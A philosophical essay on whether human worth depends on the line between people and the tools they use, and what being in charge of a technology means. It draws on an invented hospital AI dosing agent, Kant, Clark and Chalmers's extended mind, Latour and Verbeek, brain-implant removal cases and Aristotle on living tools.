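# Human worth, tools, and what it means to be in charge of a technology

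## The question and the ideas it uses

Ethics, engineering and law all study human control of technology, including who decides what a machine does and who answers for the results. These questions have become more pressing as machines run for longer without anyone directing each step. The worth of persons is an older subject in moral philosophy, particularly the idea that persons have a kind of worth that the things they use do not. Arguing that people must stay in charge of machines because people are not machines themselves involves both subjects.

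### The infusion pump

In an invented case, a patient recovering from surgery gets a painkiller through an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. Too little leaves her in pain, and too much can stop her breathing. A nurse reads the doctor's order and sets the pump to two millilitres an hour, and the pump delivers the drug at that rate until the nurse changes the setting.

Some years later the hospital buys a pump with a sensor. The nurse now types in a range, from one to four millilitres, and the pump adjusts the rate within that range as the patient's breathing changes. Later still the hospital installs an AI agent, which is software that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. The hospital assigns it the dosing for a ward of thirty beds and instructs it to keep the patients comfortable and safe. The agent reads the charts, sets the rate on every pump, reorders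 drugs from the pharmacy and messages the night nurse when a syringe needs changing. She can stop the agent from a screen at her desk.

At each stage, who is using what, and who is in charge?

The hand-set pump is a tool, which is a thing that someone uses as a means to an end that the user, not the thing, has set. The nurse is almost in charge of it. Control is the capacity to bring something into the states one wants and keep it there across a range of circumstances. Being in charge also requires the authority to set the thing's ends and the duty to answer for it. The nurse has control of the pump and must answer for any mistake she makes in setting it. But she has only part of the authority over its ends, because the doctor chose the drug and the dose, and the patient agreed to the treatment. Even with a simple machine, people divide up the parts of being in charge.

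The adjusting pump still serves a purpose that people set, and the nurse still uses it. But when it raises the rate from two millilitres to three and a half, no person has chosen that rate. The nurse chose the limits, and an engineer at the manufacturer, who knew nothing about this patient, chose the rule.

On the ward the answers start to differ. The software operates the pumps, the hospital operates the software, and the nurse changes the syringe when the message about it arrives. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define the user of an AI agent as whoever makes the initial request for its services, whether a human or another AI agent. An agent can therefore be a user and be used at the same time, as when a chatbot passes a person's medical question to a specialist medical agent. Their definition doesn't cover requests made to people, but if it did, the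 ward agent would count as a user of the nurse. The pseudonymous blogger Hilarius Bookbinder makes a similar point in *Is AI a tool or are you?*, arguing that a tool increases what a person can do, and that someone who depends on it completely has lost that increase and may have become the tool.

Still, the ward agent did not choose pain relief as its goal. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2026, in *Agency in Humans and AI*) observe that, for now, AI agents get their goals mostly from the humans operating them, but have some latitude over sub-goals and plans. By the definition above, the ward agent is a tool, though an unusual one because it operates other tools. It is harder to say who is in charge of it during the night. The hospital's managers have the authority, but they are asleep. The nurse has a stop button but is looking after thirty patients. The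 firm that sold the software understands it best but has no duty of care to any particular patient.

### Two questions that people run together

The case raises two questions. Does the moral worth of the nurse and her patient depend on a clear line between people and the tools they use? And what would it take for people to be in charge of something like the ward agent?

Some writers treat who should direct a machine and whether people rank above it as one question. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan uses the word "tool" to settle both. She is replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool. She distinguishes three framings of AI, as competitor, collaborator and tool, and defends the last, in which AI stays firmly under human control and serves human purposes. She writes that this framing "elevates the man above the machine". Against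 talk of human-machine collaboration, she cites critics who think it dehumanises people by blurring the distinction between persons and artefacts.

The attraction of running the two together is real, and one can write out the reasoning, though Margaryan does not put it in these steps:

1. Persons matter in their own right because they set ends.
2. Tools set no ends, and matter only for what people can do with them.
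3. People who lose control of a technology no longer set the ends it serves.
4. So people who lose control of a technology slide towards the standing of tools.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because "set ends" means having a capacity in step 1 and getting one's way in step 3. Under sedation, the patient directs nothing, whether she has the old pump or the ward agent, and nobody concludes that she matters less than the people around her. Controlling something also doesn't settle what it is worth. Aristotle, in a passage that Bookbinder quotes, called a slave a living tool. A slaveholder could have thorough control over the person he used, but that control was no evidence about the person's worth.

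Control might still matter morally, perhaps because respect for the patient requires that a human be accountable for her dose. But that claim needs its own argument, since it doesn't follow from the fact that she is a person and the pump is not.

### Moral worth in two senses

The premise about ends and much of the vocabulary come from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant divides beings into persons and things. Things have only relative worth, as means to what somebody wants. Persons are rational beings who exist as ends in themselves, which limits what anyone may do to them. From this he derives the command to treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

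Kant's principle forbids using people "merely" as means. A patient uses a nurse's skill and a hospital uses her labour, but neither wrongs her as long as they also treat her as someone with ends of her own. Kant's example of a wrong is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will break, and so uses the lender for a purpose the lender could not possibly share. An editor's note to the text explains "humanity" as the rational capacity to set ends, use means to them and organise them into a whole. It adds that Kant intends his principle for all rational beings, whatever their species. He therefore distinguishes persons from things by whether they have reason, so a rational Martian would count as a person and a dog as a thing. Using tools is one way of exercising this rational capacity, but Kant does not make it the test.

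Kant puts the same contrast in terms of price and dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and it has dignity if it is above all price. The pump has a price and, less comfortably, so does the nurse's skill in setting it, since Kant lists skill and industry in labour among the things with a market price. On his view, a hospital that replaces her skill with software does not affect her dignity, though it may owe her something else. Kant says that dignity belongs to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. This dignity is based on autonomy, the will's power to live under laws that it gives itself.

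Besides the worth of a being, Kant speaks of the moral worth of an action, which is the credit an agent deserves for doing right for the right reasons. His best-known example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. The shopkeeper does this because honest prices are good for business, so his fairness gives no ground for crediting him with honesty. Kant uses the phrase "no true moral worth" for a more troubling case, in which a warm-hearted person helps others because spreading joy is a pleasure. He thinks such help deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem. It would earn esteem if the same person, numb with grief and feeling nothing for anyone, helped anyway out of duty. One can find this too severe and still accept that moral credit depends on why someone acted, which is the point that matters for what follows.

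The shopkeeper shows how the two senses of moral worth differ. His fair price earns no moral credit, but he still has dignity because he is capable of acting from duty, even on days when he doesn't. (Kant's wording leaves some room for argument, since he ascribes dignity to morality as well as to the capacity for it.) The pump earns no credit for a different reason. It has no motive, good or bad, even if it delivers the right dose ten thousand times. The ward agent may turn out to make fewer dosing errors than the nurse, but that is a difference in performance and has no bearing on moral worth in either sense.

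### Status, agents and autonomy

Contemporary philosophers more often speak of moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which gives others reasons to treat it in some ways and not in others. Someone who smashes the pump may wrong the hospital that owns it or the patient attached to it, but not the pump. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes thinkers who allow degrees of status, with full moral status at the top, from those such as Kant who recognise only one. Another text, *Moral Status*, ties status to having interests, which means that things can go well or badly for the being. Paintings and cars have no interests. This account excludes the pump but, unlike Kant's, includes dogs, because they have interests.

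"Agent" causes more confusion, because philosophers and computer scientists use the word differently. In philosophy, an agent is, most broadly, a being with the capacity to act. *Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a standard conception on which acting means acting intentionally, and so usually for reasons. Some philosophers also accept simpler kinds of agency in creatures that have no beliefs or intentions. Computing uses a much less demanding definition. Feng and colleagues start from the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include the adjusting pump. The Canadian research consortium IVADO (2026) warns that public and sometimes scientific writers switch between the two senses without noticing, and begin to attribute decisions and intentions to software. Chai and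 Railton prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy) and give a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner low but nonzero scores on the set.

It is safest to use "agent" alone only for a being that acts for reasons and to call the software an "AI agent", which leaves open whether the software acts for reasons too.

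The word "autonomy" is ambiguous in a similar way, and this causes more confusion. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, describes machine autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, without real-time human input. Personal autonomy is self-rule, which means acting on values that are really one's own, with the skills to reflect on them and enough worthwhile options to choose from. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, human-robot interaction researchers who define the term precisely have mostly reduced it to a single scale of human involvement. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice about how far an AI agent operates without its user, separate from the agent's ability. By this definition, a program that does sums unattended all day has much more autonomy than a very capable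 system that must consult its user before every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also separates autonomy from ability and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

"Autonomy" has different senses, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. Suppose someone argues that autonomy is the ground of dignity, that the ward agent is autonomous, and that the ward agent therefore has dignity. Each premise is true in some sense of "autonomy", but not in the same sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A machine with dignity may still be possible, but running unattended is no reason to think a machine has it. People also confuse the senses when they assume that any autonomy a machine gains is autonomy its users lose. Formosa thinks the effects are more varied than that. For example, a patient whose pump gives her steady relief no longer decides the dose, but she may be able to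 think for an afternoon as a result.

### Responsibility, and people in or on the loop

Engineers describe the person's role in terms of a decision loop. Formosa defines a human as in the loop if the machine does nothing until she decides, on the loop if she may decide but the machine will go ahead if she doesn't, and out of the loop if she cannot decide at all. The hospital could run the same ward agent in any of these ways. A nurse in the loop would have to approve every change of rate on thirty pumps, while changes would go ahead without a response from a nurse on the loop. Feng and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They describe the operator as in charge at all times. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets something it cannot resolve, such as a missing permission.

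Suppose the ward agent gives the patient in bed twelve too large a dose. Who is responsible? *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes several meanings of the word. It can mean an obligation, such as a hospital's responsibility to keep its patients safe. It can also mean only causation. A person who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. In the narrower moral sense, someone is responsible if they stand in the right relation to what they did to be properly held to account for it.

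Even that narrower sense may need dividing. Gary Watson distinguished attributing an act to a person, as a sign of what that person values, from holding the person accountable for it, which involves demands and blame and so raises questions of fairness. David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability, which concerns the person's judgement about what there was reason to do. Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defended a single unified account against him, so the division is disputed. It is still useful for separating answerability from blame in the case of bed twelve. The hospital can fairly ask the nurse why she let the change go through, and her reply, that she was resuscitating someone in bed four, may show that she deserves no blame. Being in charge brings a duty to give that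 sort of reply. If nobody can fairly be blamed, though someone should be responsible, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap.

### The three claims

Three separate claims are at stake.

- **Worth needs the line.** Human moral worth depends on a clear boundary between people, who use tools, and the tools they use.
- **Respect or responsibility needs a person in charge.** Where a technology can seriously harm people, treating them with respect, or having someone who can fairly answer for the harm, requires that a human being be in charge of it.
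- **Being in charge can be specified.** It is possible to state what being in charge consists in precisely enough to guide how people design and deploy advanced systems.

None of these entails another. Someone can hold that the patient's worth is secure whatever happens to the boundary between users and tools, and still think that the hospital wrongs her if no person answers for her dose. Someone can also accept that a person must be in charge, but doubt that anybody can say what being in charge involves on a ward of thirty beds at three in the morning. If that doubt is right, the hospital would have a duty but no way to tell whether it had met it. Those who call for "meaningful human control", control substantial enough to secure things such as responsibility or safety, are betting that the hospital can tell.

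## Where the user ends and the tool begins

Defining a tool by who decides its purpose works well for the manually set infusion pump, but less well for a twig used by a chimpanzee, a notebook someone relies on in place of memory, or a brain implant that its owner calls part of herself.

### Chimpanzees and termites

In 1960, at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, Jane Goodall saw a chimpanzee push a grass stem into a termite mound, pull it out covered in termites and eat them. She also saw chimpanzees make simple tools by stripping the leaves from twigs. At the time, many anthropologists defined humans as the animals that make tools. When Goodall told her mentor, the palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey, he replied that they would now have to redefine "tool", redefine "man", or accept chimpanzees as human.

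Leakey was right that three claims can't all be true: only humans make tools, chimpanzees make tools, and chimpanzees are not human. Biologists gave up the first. They still argue about the word "tool", but the definitions they now use would not restore the claim that only humans make tools.

Benjamin Beck gave the best-known definition of tool use in *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980). An animal uses a tool when it employs an external, unattached object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another animal or its own body. It must hold or carry the tool during or just before use, and it must be responsible for orienting it properly. By this definition, an Egyptian vulture that throws a stone at an ostrich egg is using a tool, but a gull that drops a mussel onto a rock is not, because it never holds the rock. That result is a little odd, since both birds use a stone to open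 their food. In 2011, Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck relaxed the definition to include attached objects that the animal can manipulate.

Robert St. Amant and Thomas Horton (2008) instead define tool use as exerting control over a freely manipulable external object, either to change something physically or to mediate the flow of information between the animal and its surroundings. The second purpose covers a gorilla that biologists saw using a branch to test the depth of a swamp.

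None of these definitions mentions humanity or reason, so tool use doesn't distinguish people from other animals. It doesn't distinguish beings that reason from those that don't, either, unless we credit reason to the digger wasps that pack down soil over their nests with a pebble. An essay in Church Life Journal goes further and counts a spider's web as a tool, first for sensing vibrations and only later for catching prey. (An ordinary web fails Beck's test because the spider doesn't carry it.) The essay also notes that early hominids used tools before modern frontal lobes developed, and suggests that tool use may have made human reason possible. If this conjecture is right, the first tools can't be evidence that human reason already existed.

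People do things with tools that no other animal does, and no chimpanzee's twig is the product of centuries of improvements by other chimpanzees. But tool use directly marks a role, that of the one with the goal. When a chimpanzee fishes for termites with a twig, it is the chimpanzee that has a goal, not the twig. Perhaps chimpanzees don't set ends in a demanding sense that requires being able to consider an end and reject it, but nobody else chose the goal of catching termites for them.

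The biologists' definitions also include the idea that the user does the steering, which matters more for machines. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Humane Culture?* uses this idea to distinguish tools from "mechanisms". The user of a tool, such as a bicycle or a word processor, is the main driver of the action. With a mechanism, such as a dishwasher or a GPS that tells a driver when to turn, the device does the main work and the person is a passive beneficiary. In the essay's account, the categories overlap, and smartphones belong to both.

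On that scheme the hospital's ward agent is a mechanism, though it still counts as a tool by the test of who sets the goal. The two answers are compatible because the scheme is about who steers, which is a separate question. A person using a hammer does both, so nobody needs to separate them, but an automated pump controls its own operation while a person sets its goal.

### Otto's notebook

In all these cases, it was at least obvious where the user ended. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's mind can include things outside the body that look like tools.

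Clark and Chalmers begin with three ways of telling whether a shape on a screen will fit a socket. One person rotates the shape in her mind. Another can either do that or press a button that rotates it on the screen. A third, in a science-fiction future, has a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect readers to agree that the implant's rotation is part of the person's thinking. But the button sets off the same sort of computation, so treating it differently needs a reason. The implant's being inside the skull can't be that reason, since whether the skull matters is the question.

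Players of the computer game Tetris regularly do what this example describes. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, in which rotating a piece 90 degrees took about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often rotated pieces to see whether they would fit, not only to place them.

Philosophers draw what they call the parity principle from such cases. Under this principle, if a part of the world does something that we would readily call part of thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of thinking. Clark and Chalmers then turn to belief, because a sceptic could accept this principle about processes and still hold that beliefs exist only inside the skull.

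Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
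2. Her stored information counted as a belief because of its role, which was to be available and to guide what she did.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. Lying outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
5. So Otto also believed it before he looked, and his belief consists partly of something in the notebook.

The argument depends heavily on step 3, and Clark and Chalmers list four features that make it plausible. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically accepts what he finds there. Finally, the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last feature is necessary, since someone might acquire a belief by subliminal perception. A guidebook that a tourist opens once fails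 the test, and they thought the internet would usually fail it too.

Clark and Chalmers also answer the obvious objections to step 3. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the dark, but Inga's memory has similar limits, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain and she can't recall addresses while she is asleep. Otto has to look at the page while Inga just remembers, but they think this affects only how retrieval feels, not whether the information was a belief.

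If Clark and Chalmers are right in "The Extended Mind", the notebook Otto relies on for memory is both a tool and a part of its user. They accept that Otto himself is then best regarded as a coupling of an organism with external resources. People use their hands but don't call them tools, because hands belong to the body. The notebook can still be both, because it is a tool for the organism that carries it and a part of the larger system. Whether "the user" is the organism or the larger system depends on what one is trying to explain.

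### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that the argument mistakes interacting closely with a process for being part of it. Their chapter *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, and the room's temperature depends in turn on the strip, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room.

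They also offer an account of thinking that the notebook doesn't fit. In their view, thoughts have content that doesn't derive from any convention, whereas the ink in the notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on what such marks mean. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as recalling the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones.

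Clark replied that coupling matters because it lets the notebook entry play the role of a belief in the whole system. It was never supposed to make the notebook itself think. A single neuron doesn't think either, and it would be just as silly to ask why one neuron in a monkey's visual cortex believes it is looking at a spiral. Clark also argued that a creature whose brain stored pictures of printed pages would surely remember what was on them, even though print has its meaning by convention.

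This reply works against the joke but less well against the positive view, because its success depends on how coarsely one describes the role. The notebook matches Inga's memory if the role is "stores an address and guides a walk", but not if the role is described in the detail that interests a psychologist. A critic can also reverse the parity principle and argue that if something would not count as thinking outside the head, perhaps its copy inside the head shouldn't count either. O'Regan concludes in a doctoral thesis that the appeal to underived content can't settle whether such things are part of a mind or merely enable it, and that the debate has stagnated for lack of decisive arguments.

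The stalemate matters little here, because both sides agree that Otto depends on the notebook and that a thief who took it would leave him unable to act on what he knew. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally in the way that interfering with their person does. One can accept much of that without accepting that tools are part of the person. Stealing a blind man's cane, for example, is worse than stealing an umbrella because he relies on the cane to get around.

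### Guns, scanners and the people who use them

Bruno Latour, the French sociologist and philosopher of science, thought it was a mistake to start by separating the user from the tool. In his essay *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he rejects both sides of the American debate over guns. One side says that guns kill people, and so treats the gun as the actor. The other says that people kill people, and treats the gun as a neutral instrument. Latour argues that someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may end up wanting to kill him once he has a gun in his hand. The gun changes too, because it can do things in a hand that it can't do in a drawer. For Latour, the actor is a new thing, the person with the gun, which can have a goal that the person did not start with. He concludes that responsibility for the action is shared among everything, human or not, that contributes to it.

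A speed bump shows the same thing. Planners want drivers near a school to slow down for the children's safety, but the bump makes them slow down to protect their car's suspension.

Brad Littlejohn, in an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, also attacks the idea that tools are neutral, but he still distinguishes the user from the tool. He says that even a hammer is good only for a narrow range of jobs and will ruin a screw. Yet if he uses one to crack his neighbour's skull, he will face legal action, not the manufacturer.

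The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed the idea of mediation more carefully in *What Things Do* (2005) and *Moralizing Technology* (2011). On his account, artefacts shape how people perceive the world and what they can do in it. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The image shows the fetus apart from the mother's body and lets doctors measure it against a norm, so it appears as a possible patient. The parents must then decide whether to have more tests and, after a bad result, whether to continue the pregnancy. Once the scan is available, refusing it is also a decision. The scan can have these effects even if its designers didn't intend them.

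The Church Life Journal essay gives a more everyday example of someone who takes a cheque to a homeless shelter each month. The donor has to remember it, drive there and meet the people inside, such as Joe and Betty. An automatic payment delivers the same money, but the donor no longer practises the habit and comes to see Joe and Betty only as "the homeless".

Shaping a choice isn't enough to make an artefact a chooser, since a mountain range also shapes the route of everyone who crosses it. A chooser must at least have more than one option, represent those options in some way, and select one based on something that counts for or against it. The scanner and the speed bump do none of this, and any choice reflected in the speed bump is one a traffic engineer made.

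Verbeek would accept part of this answer. He doesn't think artefacts have intentions or freedom on their own, but he ascribes moral agency to people and artefacts in combination. Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn (2011) objected that even this claims too much, because an artefact can affect how we should judge an action without being part of the agent who performed it. Their view seems better in the case of the gun. To explain what the combination adds, Latour has to distinguish the person with a grudge from the gun, and only the person can be asked why he pulled the trigger.

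This leaves open whether some other artefact might choose. The ward agent has many possible rates, can predict what each would do to a patient's breathing, and settles on one. Whether that counts as choosing depends on whether anything is a reason for the agent. Examples about guns and scanners don't help answer that question.

### The woman who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian, had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood. In 2010, when she was 49, she joined a trial of a brain implant made by NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain picked up its electrical activity, and software that had learned her patterns warned her when a seizure was likely. Leggett then stopped the seizure herself by taking a drug. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, she had averaged three seizures a month before the implant and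 had none during the two-year trial.

Then NeuroVista ran out of money. The battery would last only three years, and the researchers told the participants that the devices had to come out. Leggett tried to buy hers, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to give up the device, and her seizures returned afterwards.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a woman who had a brain implant. It reports that she felt more capable of acting, and more continuous as an agent, while she had the implant, and that she suffered lasting traumatic harm after its removal. She told the researchers that she had lost something that could never be replaced: "It was a part of me." She also said "We became one" of herself and the device, in an interview quoted in *Do Brain Implants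 Change Your Identity?*

Some of her loss was like losing any good tool. Without the device, she could no longer foresee seizures, so she could no longer safely drive or trust her plans for the day. Her grief for a missing part of herself is harder to describe as the loss of a tool. But it is one person's experience, and although it is evidence of what the device meant in her life, it doesn't prove that the device was part of her mind.

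Other people in the same trial felt differently. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen participants. Four felt more confident. One of them said the device "became me", and since her remarks match Leggett's almost word for word, she is presumably Leggett. Another patient, who had never thought of herself as an epileptic, found the device "always beeping and always red". It made her feel that she had no control, and she became depressed. Another ignored the signals and carried on as before.

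So the same device, implanted in the same way, was close to being part of one person, an intruder to another and a nuisance to a third. Being inside the body wasn't enough to make it part of the user. Clark and Chalmers's conditions distinguish these patients better. Leggett always had the device with her, could read it easily and trusted it without question, while the patient who ignored it fails the first condition. Even Leggett's case doesn't fit perfectly, because a seizure forecast is new information that she had never endorsed. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) cites an argument by Guido Cassinadri and Marcello Ienca that her implant nevertheless met the criteria for being part of her mind.

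Ienca has compared removing such a device to taking out an organ without consent, and the 2023 case report cites the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter doesn't govern a trial in Australia, so it can serve only as a moral model. The organ comparison is also incomplete because, unlike a kidney, Leggett's battery-powered implant needed someone to maintain it, which could depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Her case supports a duty to plan for maintenance before the operation at least as strongly as it supports a right to keep the device.

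Zhao and Lin concentrate on consent. People who join a trial may sign a form accepting removal of the implant at the end, before they can know what living with it is like. Zhao and Lin think this consent can be valid and still not settle the matter years later, if the person has come to depend on the device and to experience it as part of herself. They cite an earlier interview study of nine people, in which one user of a robotic arm stopped saying that she had moved the robotic arm and began to say, "I moved my arm." They propose asking for consent again at intervals, and treating a decision to leave a study as separate from a decision to give up the implant.

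It is unclear how common a loss like Leggett's is. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies that bear on the removal of neural devices. In 83% of them, medical complications led to full or partial removal, and infection was the most frequent complication. Only seven studies discussed identity, perhaps because such losses are rare or perhaps because surgeons don't ask about them. The review left out case reports on four people or fewer, and only seven of its studies concerned brain-computer interfaces. Most of the studies were about deep brain stimulation, which treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. Removing those devices has occasionally put a patient in intensive care, close to death, which is a serious loss under any theory of the self.

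More people will soon be at risk of such losses. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds that implants are starting to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term home use, and includes the loss of functions that people have come to depend on among the harms to track. In March 2026 China approved NEO, a system for people with paralysed hands. Zhao and Lin describe it as the first invasive brain-computer interface to enter routine clinical use anywhere. They also note that Hubei province has already listed a price of 3,139 yuan for removing such implants, and worry that removal will become the default without a matching arrangement for keeping them.

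A tool's benefits may also outlast its use, as a case from the summer of 2026 suggests. Keith Thomas broke his neck diving into a pool in 2020 and was paralysed from the chest down. *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog* (Toohey, 2026) reports that implants which bypass the damaged part of his spine now allow him to feed himself, drink from a cup and feel his dog's fur, and that his arm strength rose by 86% in 35 weeks. According to *Six years after paralysis, brain implants restored movement and touch* (ECOticias, 2026), some of the benefit remained when the implants stopped. If so, removing the device would not take away everything he gained from it, whereas Leggett's freedom from seizures lasted only as long as the warnings did.

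### A blurred line and no line

A boundary with borderline cases can still separate clear ones, so there can be a real line between users and tools despite the cases of Otto, the gunman and Leggett.

Suppose that Otto consults his notebook every time he needs it. Now imagine an Otto who forgets to look once in a hundred times, then one who forgets twice, and so on. No single lapse seems to decide whether his beliefs are in the notebook. Yet everyone agrees that an Otto who never opens the notebook doesn't have his beliefs in it. An argument that moves from the first Otto to the last, one lapse at a time, must therefore go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp cut-off that nobody can know. Others hold that in the middle range, the claim that Otto's beliefs are in the notebook is neither true nor false, or is true only to some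 degree. Nearly all of them accept that the cases at the two ends remain clear. Clark and Chalmers likewise allow that in some cases there may be no fact about whether a belief is present, but deny that this makes the central cases of their thesis unclear.

To show that there is no line between user and tool, someone would have to show that even the clear cases don't differ. Chemists did this for the boundary between substances made by living things and those made in a laboratory, when they found that urea is the same substance either way. Here, someone would have to show that the nurse no more chooses goals than her syringe does, and none of the hard cases comes close to showing that.

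Some of the apparent blur also comes from treating four separate questions as one: where the body ends, who steers the device, who sets its purpose and who would suffer if it were lost. For a nurse with a hand-set pump, all four put the line between user and tool in the same place. Leggett's implant was inside her body, ran without her steering it, served a purpose that she and its makers had agreed on, and left her bereft when she lost it. Each of the four questions has a fairly clear answer for the implant, even though there is no single answer to whether it was "really" a tool.

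Sometimes people need a sharp rule where the facts are gradual, as when the law fixes an age of adulthood. Zhao and Lin's proposal to ask again before removing an implant is such a rule. To follow it, a surgeon needs to find out what the patient wants now and what she would lose, but doesn't have to decide whether the implant is part of her.

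## Whether human worth depends on the line between users and tools

Rita Leggett's surgeon doesn't need a sharp line between people and tools, but Margaryan cites critics of human-machine collaboration who think that blurring it dehumanises people. In *Anthropological Crisis or Crisis in Moral Status*, Llorca Albareda (2024) describes a wider fear that machines will acquire the properties that used to define human beings and leave people without a definition of themselves, though he thinks this crisis is only apparent.

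With the help of Kant's distinction between dignity and price, one can turn the fear into an argument about worth:

1. Persons have dignity, and tools have only a price.
2. People may use whatever has only a price merely as a means.
3. So everything must fall clearly on one side or the other, or people won't know how they may treat it.
4. So if the line between users and tools blurs, human worth is insecure.

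The word "insecure" makes the conclusion ambiguous. It could mean that people would have less worth, or only that others would be more likely to ignore the worth they have. On the second reading, people would keep their worth, just as a broken lock makes a house easier to rob but doesn't change who owns its contents. Human worth depends on the line between users and tools only if the argument supports the first reading.

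### The weaver and the shuttle

The premise that tools have only a price is questionable because people have been used as tools. In *Politics*, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. He also calls a slave a living instrument, one that ranks above all the others. He writes that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

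Suppose someone had invented a shuttle that wove by itself, and a master had therefore let his weaver go. The weaver would no longer be a tool, although nothing about him had changed. If his worth depended on his role, the invention would have raised it, and a fault in the mechanism might lower it again. Worth that someone has in his own right can't change in this way.

Aristotle thought the weaver had less worth than a free man, but the weaver's role alone was not enough to support that view. He argued that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason without having it themselves. He also knew that the wrong people could become slaves, since by custom the victors in a war could enslave their captives, even those of the highest rank. He reports that some opponents thought law, not nature, distinguishes slaves from free people, and that slavery is therefore unjust.

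In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VIII.11), Aristotle says that a master can't be friends with a slave as a slave, because a slave is a living tool and a tool is a lifeless slave. But the master can be friends with him as a human being, since there is some justice between any people who can share in laws and agreements. On this view, a man can be a tool and still have a claim to justice. The passage fits badly with the theory of natural slaves, because it is hard to see how someone without reason of his own could make an agreement.

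If "tool" in the first premise means a role, the premise is false, because slaveholders forced that role on people who had full worth. If it means an object that doesn't matter in its own right, the premise is true but trivial. The infusion pump has no dignity whether or not the nurse is using it, so being used isn't the reason it has none.

A milder complaint about modern work also depends on the difference between a person's role and their worth. Margaryan warns that plans for people to work as "trainers" and "sustainers" of AI make them mere cogs in AI systems. The nurse who changes a syringe whenever the ward agent messages her might feel the same. But if the job had really reduced her worth to that of a cog, treating her as one wouldn't wrong her, and her complaint would make no sense.

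### The poor man's slave

The rest of the argument assumes that everything is either a person or a thing that people may use however they like. Aristotle called the ox the poor man's slave. It has a market price and works for the farmer's ends, but it also feels pain, and a farmer who beats it for fun does something wrong. Kant thought such cruelty was wrong because it damages the farmer's character and so affects how he treats other people. Many philosophers now think that the farmer also wrongs the ox. On either view, he may not use the ox however he likes, even though he can sell it.

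Two categories, users and tools, are too few. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, Risse (2019) observes that human rights protect all humans and only humans, while everything else has some other moral status. He thinks this picture may become too simple, and that people should prepare for more kinds of moral status, possibly including some for machines. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott objects to calling robots just tools. A robot might be a tool and also something with which a person has a reciprocal relationship and an emotional bond, and he thinks that insisting it is a tool hides the questions raised by its being both.

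Some beings will be hard to classify. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much a lobster feels, if it feels anything. But, as with Otto and his notebook, a hard case doesn't make the clear ones uncertain, so doubt about the lobster is no reason to doubt that a fisherman feels.

### What worth rests on

The argument that a blurred line between users and tools makes human worth insecure assumes that people get their worth from the difference between using tools and being one. The numbered version leaves this assumption out. According to Llorca Albareda, most arguments about moral status hold that a being has it if and only if it has a certain property, and they disagree about which property. The main candidates are rational nature, sentience and membership of the human species. In a fourth kind of theory, moral status depends on relationships instead.

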